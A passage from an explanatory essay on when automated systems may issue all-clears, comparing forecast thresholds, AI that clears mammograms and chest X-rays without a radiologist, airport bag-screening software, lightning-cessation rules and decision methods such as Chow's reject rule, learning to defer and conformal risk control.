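Even that estimate may be optimistic. Yu and colleagues split their days at random, so days from the same storm could appear in both the training and test data. Ali and colleagues trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, which is closer to real use. They also left out periods when a storm was already under way. That exclusion matters because much of the skill in Sadykov's daily forecasts came from knowing whether protons were already arriving, and astronauts don't need a forecast to know that a storm has begun.

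In one test, Yu and colleagues set the cut-off for raising an alarm at the point that gave the highest Heidke score. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it fixes the trade-off between misses and false alarms without accounting for how much harm each would do to the user. A cautious user who received the probability might get more from these models by lowering the cut-off, which requires no retraining.

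### Use on a crewed flight

The CLEAR center has made forecasts during one crewed flight, Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. The University of Michigan's *Ahead of the Flare* reports that a machine-learning model estimated the probability of a hazardous storm every day of the mission. NASA monitored the model as a demonstration, while the agency's radiation analysts watched sensors inside the capsule and were ready to alert Mission Control.

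The official forecasts followed a similar division of labour. The Space Weather Prediction Center's *SWPC Decision-Support for Artemis II* (2026) describes NOAA's forecasters as advisers who help their partners make informed decisions. NASA's Space Radiation Analysis Group would then decide whether the crew should take shelter. Before launch, Jamie Favors, director of NASA's space weather program, told David that the teams would provide "the all-clear forecasting" as well as news of any event (*Could bad space weather endanger the Artemis 2 moon astronauts?*).

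NOAA issued more than 40 watches, warnings and alerts during the mission, but no major radiation storm occurred. The flight showed that a machine-learning forecast could run daily alongside the official ones, but it couldn't test whether the model would have missed a major storm.

### Recipients who need a yes or no

Critics of this view argue that people who have to decide quickly need an answer, and that a probability alone leaves the hardest part of the decision to the person with the least time and knowledge. An astronaut halfway through a repair can't do much with a 3 percent chance of a storm, and neither can a parent deciding at night whether to wake the children after a tremor.

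Supporters reply that people can agree on the threshold in advance. Before a spacewalk, mission managers can compare the harm a radiation storm could do with the loss from cancelling a task, then set the highest risk they will accept. The astronaut then hears only "continue" or "come inside". Forecasters and NASA staff rehearsed their roles in a simulated radiation storm a year before Artemis II, early enough to address any disagreements about when to act.

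A system can also show the threshold next to its all-clear. Predictive Science's *All-Clear Consensus*, a web page that collects storm forecasts, lists each model's all-clear, probability and threshold. A mission manager who thinks a threshold is too high can ignore the all-clear and use the probability.

But once people have agreed on a threshold, a system that applies it automatically is giving all-clears itself. It differs from an ordinary yes-or-no system in that the people at risk, or someone acting for them, chose how much risk to accept. This is easier to arrange for four astronauts than for a city, where people's losses vary and nobody can consult each person. An agency can still offer more than one answer, just as missions and spacewalks have separate definitions. In L'Aquila, an agency could have given households one threshold for sleeping indoors and hospitals another for moving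 their patients.

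## The view that AI may clear alone where it misses no more than people do

Supporters of a third view, the human-parity standard, argue that an AI system may give the all-clear alone if it misses no more dangers than the people who do the job now. They base the clearance threshold on the risk that people already accept, rather than on a judgment of how much worse a missed danger is than a needless precaution, which people often disagree about. Patients go home after a radiologist finds nothing wrong, although radiologists miss some cancers, and passengers board after a screener has glanced at their bags.

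Radiologists working without AI miss many breast cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial. In its comparison group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram without AI and caught 73.8 percent of the cancers, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round.

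People miss dangers partly because most of what they look at is harmless. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review, reports that between 1 and 20 percent of chest X-rays show disease and suggests that reading so many normal images may make radiologists more likely to overlook an abnormal one.

Radiologists are also scarce. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article about the United Kingdom, describes reporting delays at many centres that lack staff. A patient whose X-ray is waiting to be read has neither an all-clear nor a diagnosis, so the choice may be between having software read it now and waiting for a radiologist.

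The medical systems that clear cases alone still leave many others to people. The human-parity standard tests whether people can safely stop looking at the cases the software clears.

### A breast-screening trial in Córdoba

The most direct test so far is AITIC, a trial in the breast-screening programme of Córdoba, Spain, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Between March 2022 and January 2024, the trial enrolled 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 attending their routine two-yearly exam. Of these, 17,333 had an ordinary digital mammogram and 13,968 had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of thin slices.

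Every exam went through two strategies in parallel. In the standard one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, a commercial program called Transpara first gave the exam a risk score from 1 to 10. In that strategy, exams that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read those that scored 8 to 10 with the program's help. Because both strategies covered the same women, the results could not be due to one group being healthier than the other.

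OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial under the same title, gives the detailed counts.

| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Total readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Cancers that only this strategy found | 24 | 54 |
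| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8 percent | 5.5 percent |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.19 percent | 13.23 percent |

The AI strategy cut the radiologists' readings by 63.6 percent and found 30 more cancers, an increase of 15.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 6.6 to 24.4 percent). But it also recalled roughly 220 more women, an increase of 14.8 percent. The team had decided in advance to tolerate a relative increase in recalls of no more than 5 percent.

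The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Standard reading missed 54 of them and the AI strategy missed 24. In 13 of those 24 cases, radiologists had read the exam with the program's help and missed the cancer. The program had cleared the other 11 without a radiologist reading them. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a post from the company that makes Transpara, compares only those 11 misses with the 54 in standard reading. Counting all misses under both strategies gives 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

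For a woman whose exam the program cleared, the important figure is the false omission rate. The program cleared 19,917 exams, and 11 of those women are known to have had cancer:

11 / 19,917 = 0.055 percent, or about 1 in 1,811

Across the trial, 252 of 31,301 women had a known cancer, or about 1 in 124. Women who were cleared were therefore about 15 times less likely than average to have a known cancer.

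Until follow-up is complete, the false omission rate of 0.055 percent is a lower bound, and the actual rate is probably higher. Only the two standard readers looked at the cleared exams, so the 11 cancers are the ones they caught. Any cancer that both the program and the readers missed would be found only when the woman fell ill or came to her next screening. In MASAI, doctors diagnosed 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women after standard double reading, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If the cleared women in Córdoba had interval cancers at half that rate, there would be about 18 more cases, and the rate would rise to about 1 in 700. Some of those tumours would have started growing after the exam, so not all of them would be false all-clears.

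American radiologists asked in 2020 for more rigorous testing before AI read scans without a physician. AITIC partly meets that request, but it covers only one screening unit and one program.

### What reading the cleared exams would have added

The AI strategy helped radiologists with the riskier exams and cleared the rest without them. Radiologists must have found the 54 extra cancers with the AI's help, because an exam that nobody reads cannot lead to a recall. Clearing exams unread could only save work or miss cancers. The trial therefore shows that the strategy as a whole found more cancers than standard reading, but not that clearing exams unread was better than having someone read them.

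If the two radiologists had also read the 19,917 cleared exams, they would have needed 39,834 more readings to find the 11 known cancers, or about 3,600 per cancer. Standard reading took about 316 per cancer. Supporters can reasonably say that a radiologist's time would save more lives elsewhere, provided that the hospital does use it there.

ScreenPoint Medical reports that for 10 of the 11 cancers (91 percent), only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything. One reader working alone would therefore have found about six of the 11 on average.

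MASAI tested something close to that middle course. In this trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, an AI program sorted the AI group's mammograms by risk. According to Lund University, the program sent each exam to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. A radiologist therefore read every exam, even those with the lowest scores. Radiologists' workload still fell by 44 percent, and they found 29 percent more cancers, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The women in the AI group later had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, about 12 percent fewer than the 1.76 in the comparison group, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both.

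MASAI has the follow-up that AITIC lacks, but it provides no direct evidence about exams that nobody reads. It also raises the standard that a program working alone would have to meet. If radiologists do better with AI help than without it, and a health service can afford that arrangement, then the human standard becomes radiologists with AI help, and a program that only matched two unaided readers would fall short of it.

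### Chest X-rays

Software has been able to clear chest X-rays alone in Europe since 2022, when the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink. The program reports an X-ray as normal when it finds, with high confidence, no abnormality, and leaves the others to radiologists. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* calls it the first approved imaging program to make a diagnosis on its own. A hospital that adopts it starts with an audit of old X-rays, then has radiologists and Oxipit's staff check its reports before letting it report alone. The company's chief executive said that ChestLink had made no clinically relevant errors in more than a year of supervised pilots.

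AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a later study by Vadera and colleagues in the UK, who compared ChestLink's verdicts with clinicians' reports on 82,761 X-rays. ChestLink cleared 9,821 of them, but the clinicians had reported abnormalities in 426 of those. The researchers judged 15 of these disagreements clinically significant, which is 0.15 percent of the cleared X-rays. Because the study compared ChestLink with the clinicians' reports, the count would not include abnormalities that the clinicians also missed.

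Two earlier studies produced similar figures for abnormalities of any kind. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) covers another program at two British hospital groups. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals.

| | British hospital groups (2023) | UK ChestLink comparison | Danish hospitals (2023) |
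|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all X-rays cleared | 20 percent | about 12 percent | 8.5 percent |
| Cleared X-rays with any abnormality | about 4 percent | 4.3 percent | 7.7 percent |
| Cleared X-rays with a serious abnormality | none | 0.15 percent (15 cases) | 0.8 percent (1 case) |

The studies defined "serious" differently, so the last row allows only a rough comparison. The British study's headline error rate is 0.77 percent, or 36 X-rays, but the program's negative predictive value was 0.96, so about 4 percent of the X-rays it cleared were not normal. The 4 percent is the relevant figure for a patient who gets an all-clear, because it covers only cleared X-rays. The two figures are consistent if the 0.77 percent is a share of all the X-rays, including those the program did not clear.

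The Danish tool has the highest false omission rate in the table, with about 1 in 13 of its clearances wrong, but it missed far fewer abnormal X-rays than the radiologists did. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100, a sensitivity of 99.1 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for the radiologists' reports. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8 and 93.5 percent. The false omission rate was high because 72 percent of these patients had an abnormal X-ray. In a group where only 5 percent did, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 1 in 590 clearances wrong. A tool that misses less than people do can therefore still give unreliable all-clears where abnormalities are common, and it is safest to use among people who are mostly well.

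### Where AI clears patients today

Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania, uses ChestLink for the X-rays that people need for a job or a licence. According to a case study by Oxipit, the program clears about 80 percent of them, and the examining doctor then proceeds without waiting for a radiologist. The clinic's reimbursement rules still require a radiologist to sign every report, but in practice the signature comes after people have relied on the program's all-clear.

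Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands checked ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays and found that it could clear 15 to 20 percent of them with 99.9 percent sensitivity. According to another Oxipit case study, the hospital has not let the program report alone because it understands Dutch and European law to require a physician's validation. The hospital is studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would be acceptable, since the program could then clear many more X-rays. The parity standard would permit the lower sensitivity as long as the program still missed no more than radiologists do.

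In January 2025, a public clinic in Singapore began a pilot in which family doctors may act immediately when the software rates a chest X-ray as normal, with a radiologist's report following by the next day. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* notes that doctors who are unsure can ask for the radiologist's reading sooner. The radiologist's report could correct a false all-clear within about a day, if the clinic can still reach the patient.

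The broadest permission is for tuberculosis. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when health workers screen people aged 15 and over for the disease. WHO calls the recommendation conditional and the evidence low-certainty, and it kept the recommendation in a 2025 guideline. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that the approvals came in June 2025. The case for parity is strong where no radiologist is available, because otherwise nobody would read the X-ray. But the all-clear covers only tuberculosis, and a patient could reasonably but wrongly take "no sign of TB" to mean that a doctor has checked their lungs for everything else.

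In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received European certification for breast screening software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. At least one radiologist still reads each remaining mammogram, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports Vara's estimate that about 97 percent of screening images are normal, which indicates how much reading such software might eventually remove.

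Vara also cites a very large German study of its system, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists read the mammograms and could use AI as an aid, so the study resembles MASAI more than AITIC. ScreenPoint Medical said in March 2026 that neither its American regulatory clearance nor its European certificate covered the use of Transpara in Córdoba to clear mammograms that no radiologist had read.

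These are still exceptions. When the imaging company Sectra (2026) announced in March that it was buying Oxipit, it said that most AI in radiology only supports the radiologist's decision.

### Bags that raise no alarm

Airports are moving towards the same arrangement. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC) tests security equipment and publishes a list of what has passed. The list has two systems that automatically detect prohibited items in X-ray images of bags, both added in 2026 (ECAC, 2026). SeeTrue's software, which runs on scanners from Analogic and Rapiscan, was listed on 7 January, and Smiths Detection's system for its own scanners on 10 April.

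An airport could use such software to mark suspicious shapes for a screener who looks at every bag. It would save more with "image on alarm only", in which the screener sees a bag's image only if the software raises an alarm. If there is no alarm, the passenger picks up the bag without anyone having looked inside it or at its image. This implied all-clear removes the chance that a screener will notice something odd that the developers never trained the software to find.

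ECAC's certification is narrow. Each entry on its list names the exact version of the detection software and the tray models. When Smiths Detection changed its configuration in May, ECAC had to confirm that the change did not affect detection. But the list gives no detection rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether the software misses more than a screener does. It also does not identify which airports have stopped showing screeners the other images.

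Airports have to send test items through to find out how often screening software misses prohibited items, because routine use will not reveal this as it can in medicine. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years, but if a passenger carries a forgotten knife on board and never takes it out, nobody learns of the error. Misses are also hard to notice because prohibited items are rare. If 1 bag in 10,000 contained one and the software missed half of them, only about 1 in 20,000 cleared bags would contain a prohibited item. An airport could run for years on that record without learning how poor the detector was.

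### Equal numbers of misses, unequal harm

The parity standard compares the number of misses, but some misses are much worse than others. Plesner and colleagues examined this in a second Danish study of 1,961 patients, summarised in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). Radiologists had reported 158 abnormal X-rays as unremarkable, a sensitivity of 87.2 percent. The researchers adjusted an AI tool until it also missed 158. A chest radiologist then judged how serious each miss was, without knowing whether the AI or a radiologist had made it.

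The tool and the radiologists were now equal by the parity standard, but the tool's mistakes were more severe on average. Plesner thought this was probably because radiologists, unlike the software, take the patient's situation into account. One woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and sent her for a CT scan. The tool missed it even at 98 percent sensitivity, but caught it at 99 percent.

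In the clearance threshold, L varies from miss to miss. If the software's misses do twice as much harm on average as a radiologist's, it can miss only half as many before patients are worse off. Plesner likewise said that a tool that clears X-rays alone must be more sensitive than the radiologist. The study suggests that this is possible. At sensitivities of 98 percent or more, the tool made fewer critical misses than the reports had, and it could still clear 24.5 to 52.7 percent of the unremarkable X-rays. However, only one radiologist graded the harm, and Plesner wanted a trial in live use before hospitals adopted the method widely.

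Counting cancers has a similar weakness. In Córdoba, the AI strategy found 10.1 percent more invasive cancers and 35 percent more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some carcinomas in situ would never have harmed the patient, so the gain in health may be smaller than the gain in detection. It could also be larger if doctors could treat the additional invasive cancers early.

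Averages can also hide a group for which the software does badly. Nine of the 11 cancers that Transpara cleared in Córdoba were in tomosynthesis exams. The workload figures imply that the program cleared about 9,150 of those exams and 10,760 ordinary mammograms, so its false omission rate was about 1 in 1,000 for tomosynthesis and 1 in 5,400 for mammography. With only 11 cases, chance may account for some of the gap. Radiologists may also be better at seeing cancer in tomosynthesis, which would have exposed more of the program's mistakes there. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Elías-Cabot and colleagues called for more research on AI in tomosynthesis. Mathur, McNally and colleagues (2025) write in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* that few studies have assessed AI support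 in everyday practice, especially with tomosynthesis.

The gap affects whether the AI strategy is fair. Fifty-four women had a cancer that only the AI strategy found, and 24 had one that only standard reading found. A strategy that saves more people overall may therefore still harm some who would have been safe before. A woman who doesn't know which group she will fall into has good reason to prefer the AI strategy. But the detection rate rose only for ordinary mammograms and stayed about the same for tomosynthesis. A woman who knows she will have tomosynthesis takes on the risk that the AI will wrongly clear a scan no person reads, without a better chance of having her cancer found. A programme could limit AI clearance to ordinary mammograms or set a stricter cut-off for tomosynthesis.

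In other cases, a wrong all-clear harms people other than the person who receives it. A person with undetected tuberculosis can infect their family, and a weapon in a cleared bag threatens the other passengers. A patient might agree to an AI reading to get a faster result, but the people they could infect haven't agreed to it.

The standard also depends on which people the software has to match. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one mammography program did better than 61 percent of 101 radiologists. A clinic whose radiologists belong to the other 39 percent would lose by replacing them. The recommendations also report that AI did clearly better than people in studies set up to compare readers, but about equally well when researchers used radiologists' past readings from real screening. Which abnormalities count also affects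 the standard. Radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3 percent in the first Danish study, which counted every abnormality, and 87.2 percent in the second, which ignored unremarkable ones.

### One flaw at every site

Two radiologists with the same miss rate usually miss different things, which is why a second reader helps. But if a program overlooks a certain kind of tumour, it does so in every clinic that uses it, and no other copy is better at spotting it. The problem is worse at airports, because smugglers can look for objects that the software misses. Someone who finds one can carry it through every airport with the same system, whereas human screeners differ from one another and from day to day.

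Vara (2026) states that more than half of Germany's organised breast-screening programme runs on its software, with over 250,000 screenings a month. If the software cleared the same share of those exams unread as Transpara did in Córdoba, it would clear about 159,000 a month. A flaw that caused one additional false all-clear in every 10,000 cleared exams would be too rare for a single clinic to notice, but would affect about 16 women a month across the programme.

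One advantage of a shared program is that the company can correct a flaw at every site at once, which nobody can do for a whole profession's blind spots. Vara's monitoring system sets the cut-off separately for each site and tracks changes in the mammography equipment and in daily performance, so it might detect that a new scanner has distorted the scores. It would be harder to detect that the program has never recognised a certain kind of tumour, because the scores would look normal. The evidence would come from interval cancers and the next screening round, up to two years later. By then, at 16 women a month, nearly 400 women would have gone home with an undetected cancer because of the flaw.

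## The view that AI should clear confident cases and pass on the rest

Transpara and ChestLink already leave the exams they do not clear to radiologists. Supporters of the fourth view would build every AI system that issues all-clears this way. Each system would output clear, danger, or no verdict. Giving no verdict is called abstention, or deferral when the case goes to a named person or a further test.

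A system that can only clear or warn has to guess when the evidence is weak, and a wrong guess may get someone hurt or close a safe building. Passing the case on avoids the guess, but a second review takes time and money and can also be wrong.

### Chow's rule

In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should refuse to decide. He developed the idea in a 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Applied to the clearance threshold, his rule adds a third choice, passing the case on, to clearing and warning. As before, p is the probability of danger, and the average loss is pL from clearing and (1 − p)C from warning. A is the average loss from passing a case on, including the reviewer's time, the delay, and the harm from the reviewer's errors.

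Clearing has a lower expected loss than deferring when pL < A, or p < A/L. Warning has a lower expected loss than deferring when (1 − p)C < A, or p > 1 − A/C. The system should defer when p is between A/L and 1 − A/C.

Suppose a false all-clear costs 10,000, a false alarm 100 and a deferral 10.

| Probability of danger | Cost of clearing | Cost of warning | Cost of deferring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
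| 0.05 percent | 5 | 99.95 | 10 | Clear |
| 1 percent | 100 | 99 | 10 | Defer |
| 50 percent | 5,000 | 50 | 10 | Defer |
| 95 percent | 9,500 | 5 | 10 | Warn |

The system should clear cases when the probability of danger is below 0.1 percent, warn when it is above 90 percent and defer everything in between. If it could not defer, its clearance threshold would be 100/10,100, or about 1 percent. The option to defer therefore makes the clearance threshold about ten times stricter.

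Deferring can be the best option only if its expected loss, A, is no more than about 99. A system that can't defer has only two choices, and it does worst at a risk of about 1 percent, where either choice has an expected loss of about 99.

Under this rule, treating a miss as unacceptable in all circumstances makes L infinite, so the clearance threshold falls to zero and the system clears nothing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, found this when they looked for the best way to run a commercial mammography program under a "strictly non-negligent" policy. The program cleared nobody and deferred every exam except the most certain cancers.

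### Declaring a thunderstorm's lightning over

With lightning, the further test can be a few more minutes of watching the storm. Under the usual 30–30 rule, people go indoors if thunder follows a flash within 30 seconds and stay there until 30 minutes after the last flash. The wait is expensive for airports and building sites, yet *Lightning Cessation Guidance Using Polarimetric Radar Data and Lightning Mapping Array* (2022) notes that storms sometimes produce another flash after more than 30 quiet minutes.

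The US Air Force's 45th Weather Squadron issues lightning warnings for Cape Canaveral and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where nearly 25,000 people worked in the 2000s. Its forecasters were reasonably satisfied with how they started warnings, but they kept most of them in effect too long because they had no objective guidance on when to end them. In *Developing empirical lightning cessation forecast guidance*, Stano, Fuelberg and Roeder (2010) tried to provide that guidance by studying 116 isolated summer storms that produced nearly 17,000 flashes.

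For each storm, they measured the longest gap between consecutive flashes. Suppose a storm flashes five times in quick succession, goes quiet for 10 minutes, and then flashes twice more, 2 minutes apart. A forecaster who waits only 2 minutes after each flash will send people outside before the last two flashes. The forecaster would have to wait more than 10 minutes to avoid this.

Stano and his co-authors used 100 of the storms to develop five schemes for predicting how long to wait, one of them in three versions, and tested the schemes on the other 16. In the table, a negative number means the typical wait was too short.

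| Scheme | Storms cleared too early, out of 16 | Median error in the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 7 | 0.3 minutes |
| Regression on morning weather-balloon data | 4 | 2.3 minutes |
| Regression on balloon and storm data | 4 | 2.4 minutes |
| Regression including data not available in real time | 9 | −0.1 minutes |
| Trend based on the storm's duration | 3 | 1.6 minutes |
| Height of the strongest radar echo | 2 | 9.2 minutes |
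| Fixed wait of 15 minutes (95th percentile) | 2 | 11.2 minutes |
| Fixed wait of 25 minutes (99.5th percentile) | 0 | 21.2 minutes |

Four of the five schemes would have ended warnings too early. The fifth ignored the details of each storm and waited a fixed time, chosen so that 95 or 99.5 percent of the 100 storms had no gap longer than the wait. Only the 25-minute version was safe in all 16 test storms.

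The more detailed schemes failed because most storms were alike. Three-quarters had no gap longer than 7.5 minutes, so the schemes usually predicted short waits, but three of the test storms had gaps of 11.1, 22 and 23.2 minutes. The regression with the extra data had a median error of a tenth of a minute, yet it cleared 9 of the 16 storms too early. Even a very precise forecast can be useless as an all-clear if it is too short about as often as it is too long. Adding 5 minutes to each of the regression's predictions would have made it safe in 15 of the 16 storms.

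The 25-minute wait also depended partly on luck. The storm with the longest gap, nearly 28 minutes, was among the 100 that the researchers used to set the wait. They then divided the storms in ten other ways. When that storm fell into the test group, the calculated wait was too short to cover either its gap or the 23.2-minute gap in the other storm. Stano and colleagues found nothing that would have identified these storms in advance. They had also left out storms that merged with others, so the storms in their sample were weaker and shorter-lived than Florida storms in general.

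They fitted a curve to the chance of another flash after a quiet spell:

chance of another flash = 1.3975 × e^(−0.226 × quiet minutes)

That gives about 15 percent after 10 minutes, 4.7 percent after 15, 1.5 percent after 20 and 0.16 percent after 30. Someone with the 0.1 percent threshold from the example above would have to wait 32 minutes, slightly longer than the traditional rule. The 32-minute figure is an extrapolation, because no storm in the sample had a gap that long.

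The squadron began using a modified version in 2008. Forecasters consider ending a warning after 15 quiet minutes if the storm is isolated and they don't expect it to redevelop. If thick cloud from the storm remains nearby, they wait 30 minutes or more, or 20 if ground instruments show only a weak electric field. This lets them clear the clear-cut storms quickly and take more time to judge the doubtful ones. Warnings became about 5 to 10 minutes shorter, a 22 percent improvement.

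A later model estimates the probability that lightning has ended. Patton and Fuelberg (2018), in *Probabilistic Guidance for Lightning Cessation Within Isolated Convection Near Cape Canaveral, Florida*, followed 184 isolated storms minute by minute. Their model uses the strength of the radar echo and the presence of graupel, soft ice pellets whose collisions help charge a cloud. The model clears the storm once the probability passes a chosen level. Until then, the warning stays in place and the model recalculates the probability every minute.

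They tested levels of 95, 97.5 and 99 percent. At 95 percent, the model cleared the median storm 9 minutes after its last flash, 21 minutes sooner than the 30-minute rule. Even at 99 percent, the median wait was shorter than under the squadron's guidance. Lightning returned after the model's all-clear in roughly two of the 184 storms, or about 1 percent.

Those results may be optimistic. Training and testing both used random minutes from the same set of storms, so the model had probably already seen part of most storms it cleared in testing. *Using Radar-Derived Parameters to Develop Probabilistic Guidance for Lightning Cessation*, the journal article on this work, calls for tests on much larger datasets with other types of storm. A model that recalculates every minute also has many chances to clear the same storm wrongly. For people waiting indoors, the share of storms it clears too early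 therefore matters more than its accuracy in a typical minute.

The 2022 study tested 75 simpler radar rules on 23 storms around Washington, D.C., and 28 of the rules ended at least one warning too early. The best three ended no warnings too early and saved an average of 6 minutes over the 30-minute rule, although they were faster in only 17 of the 23 storms. With so many rules and so few storms, some would probably have had a perfect record by chance. According to the study, the Florida radar model had worked less well around Washington, where it took longer to clear storms.

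### Error and coverage

Patton and Fuelberg could make their model more cautious by raising the level from 95 to 99 percent. Computer scientists call this kind of adjustment selective classification. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener set out much of its theory in a 2010 paper, *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a system by its coverage, the share of cases on which it gives a verdict, and its error rate on those cases.

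To see how the error rate changes with coverage, a developer sorts test cases from most to least certain and calculates the error rate for the most certain 10 percent, the most certain 20 percent, and so on up to all of them. If the system's certainty is informative, the error rate starts low and rises with coverage. If the error rate stays flat, the system might as well defer cases at random. *ClinNet* (2026), on a program that grades arthritis in knee X-rays, reports that accuracy on the remaining cases rose steadily as the program rejected the ones it was least certain about.

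An ordinary curve of this kind counts every error equally, so it can hide the errors that matter most for an all-clear. Kim and colleagues' method, SA-ROC, therefore sets separate targets for clearing and warning. For clearing, a hospital chooses the minimum share of cleared patients who must really be healthy, such as 99 percent, which caps the false omission rate at 1 percent. The method then finds the highest cutoff score for which the patients below it, as a group, still meet the target. These patients form the "rule-out safe zone". A zone at the top of the scale works the same way for warnings, and people review everyone in the "gray zone" between the two.

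A hospital that buys the AI program with the higher overall accuracy may get the worse one for clearing patients. Kim and colleagues tested two commercial programs on 1,000 mammograms, 400 of them from women with cancer. Given one exam with cancer and one without, the first program would score the cancer higher 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 88.2 percent for the second. But when the cut-off was set to miss no cancers, the second program could clear 290 exams and the first only 167. A single cancer with a very low score forces the cut-off down, however well the program ranks the others.

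The reversal depends on very few cases, because each program's cut-off is just below the lowest score it gave to a cancer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such cut-offs may be unstable and call for larger studies at several hospitals. Cancer was also far more common in their sample than in ordinary screening, which affects every target based on the false omission rate.

A target for a whole zone is also weaker than Chow's rule, which applies to each case. Suppose a program clears 900 patients with a 0.5 percent risk of disease and 100 with a 5 percent risk. About 9.5 of the 1,000 will have the disease, so the zone meets a 99 percent target. But the 100 patients near the edge of the zone each have five times the 1 percent risk that the target seems to imply.

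Deferral can also make a system's record look better than it is. Suppose a system sees 100 dangerous cases, warns about 60, clears 1 and defers 39. If the developer leaves out the deferred cases, sensitivity is 60 out of 61, or 98 percent. If they are included, it ranges from 60 to 99 percent, depending on how many the reviewers catch. In *The Fuzzy ROC*, Parmigiani (2019) proposed a way to plot such bounds to show how much depends on the undecided cases.

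Sarah Verboom and her colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tested a program that deferred uncertain mammograms to radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The program estimated the probability of cancer in each exam and how uncertain that estimate was. When the uncertainty was low, the program alone cleared the woman or recalled her for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam. The researchers used 41,469 past screening exams, half to set the cut-offs for these decisions and half to test them.

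| | Two radiologists read every exam | AI decides when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 100 percent | 61.9 percent |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |

Radiologists would have had 38 percent less reading to do, with almost the same results. In two illustrated cases, the program would have missed a cancer on its own, but its confidence was low, so it would have sent the exam to radiologists. However, this was a simulation on old exams, and the radiologists' verdicts came from ordinary screening. Radiologists who received only the deferred exams might read them differently.

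### Learning to defer

In selective classification, the system decides which cases to pass on based only on how certain it is. But a doubtful case is worth passing on only if the reviewer is likely to do better. Suppose an AI system misses 5 percent of dangerous timber buildings and 5 percent of dangerous brick ones, while the local engineer misses 1 percent of the timber buildings and 10 percent of the brick ones. A rule based only on the system's certainty treats both types alike, although it would be safer to send the engineer the timber buildings and have the system judge the brick ones.

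Learning to defer trains the system to make that comparison. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). The training data contain the correct answer and the reviewer's decision for each case, and the system learns from them which kinds of case the reviewer handles well.

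*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines the penalty for consulting an expert as the loss from that expert's errors plus a fixed amount. This penalty is Chow's A, except that it varies with the case and the expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers systems that choose among several experts. The experts may be people or other AI models.

The system's true loss is very hard to minimise directly because it jumps when the system switches from deciding to deferring. Researchers therefore train the system on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. They try to prove that the surrogate is "consistent", meaning that as the system approaches the lowest possible surrogate loss, it also approaches the lowest possible true loss.

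Even with such a proof, the system can't learn where a building inspector is weak without records of enough mistakes that someone later discovered. False all-clears are rare and often stay hidden, so these records are the hardest to collect. They also go out of date when a new inspector takes over.

### Conformal risk control

Unlike these two methods, conformal risk control can, within limits, guarantee how many dangers the system will miss. It grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to other kinds of error, including the share of dangers that a system misses. The method works with any model that gives each case a danger score. For an all-clear, it has four steps.

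1. Collect n past cases in which the danger was present and which the developers did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Choose α, the highest acceptable miss rate.
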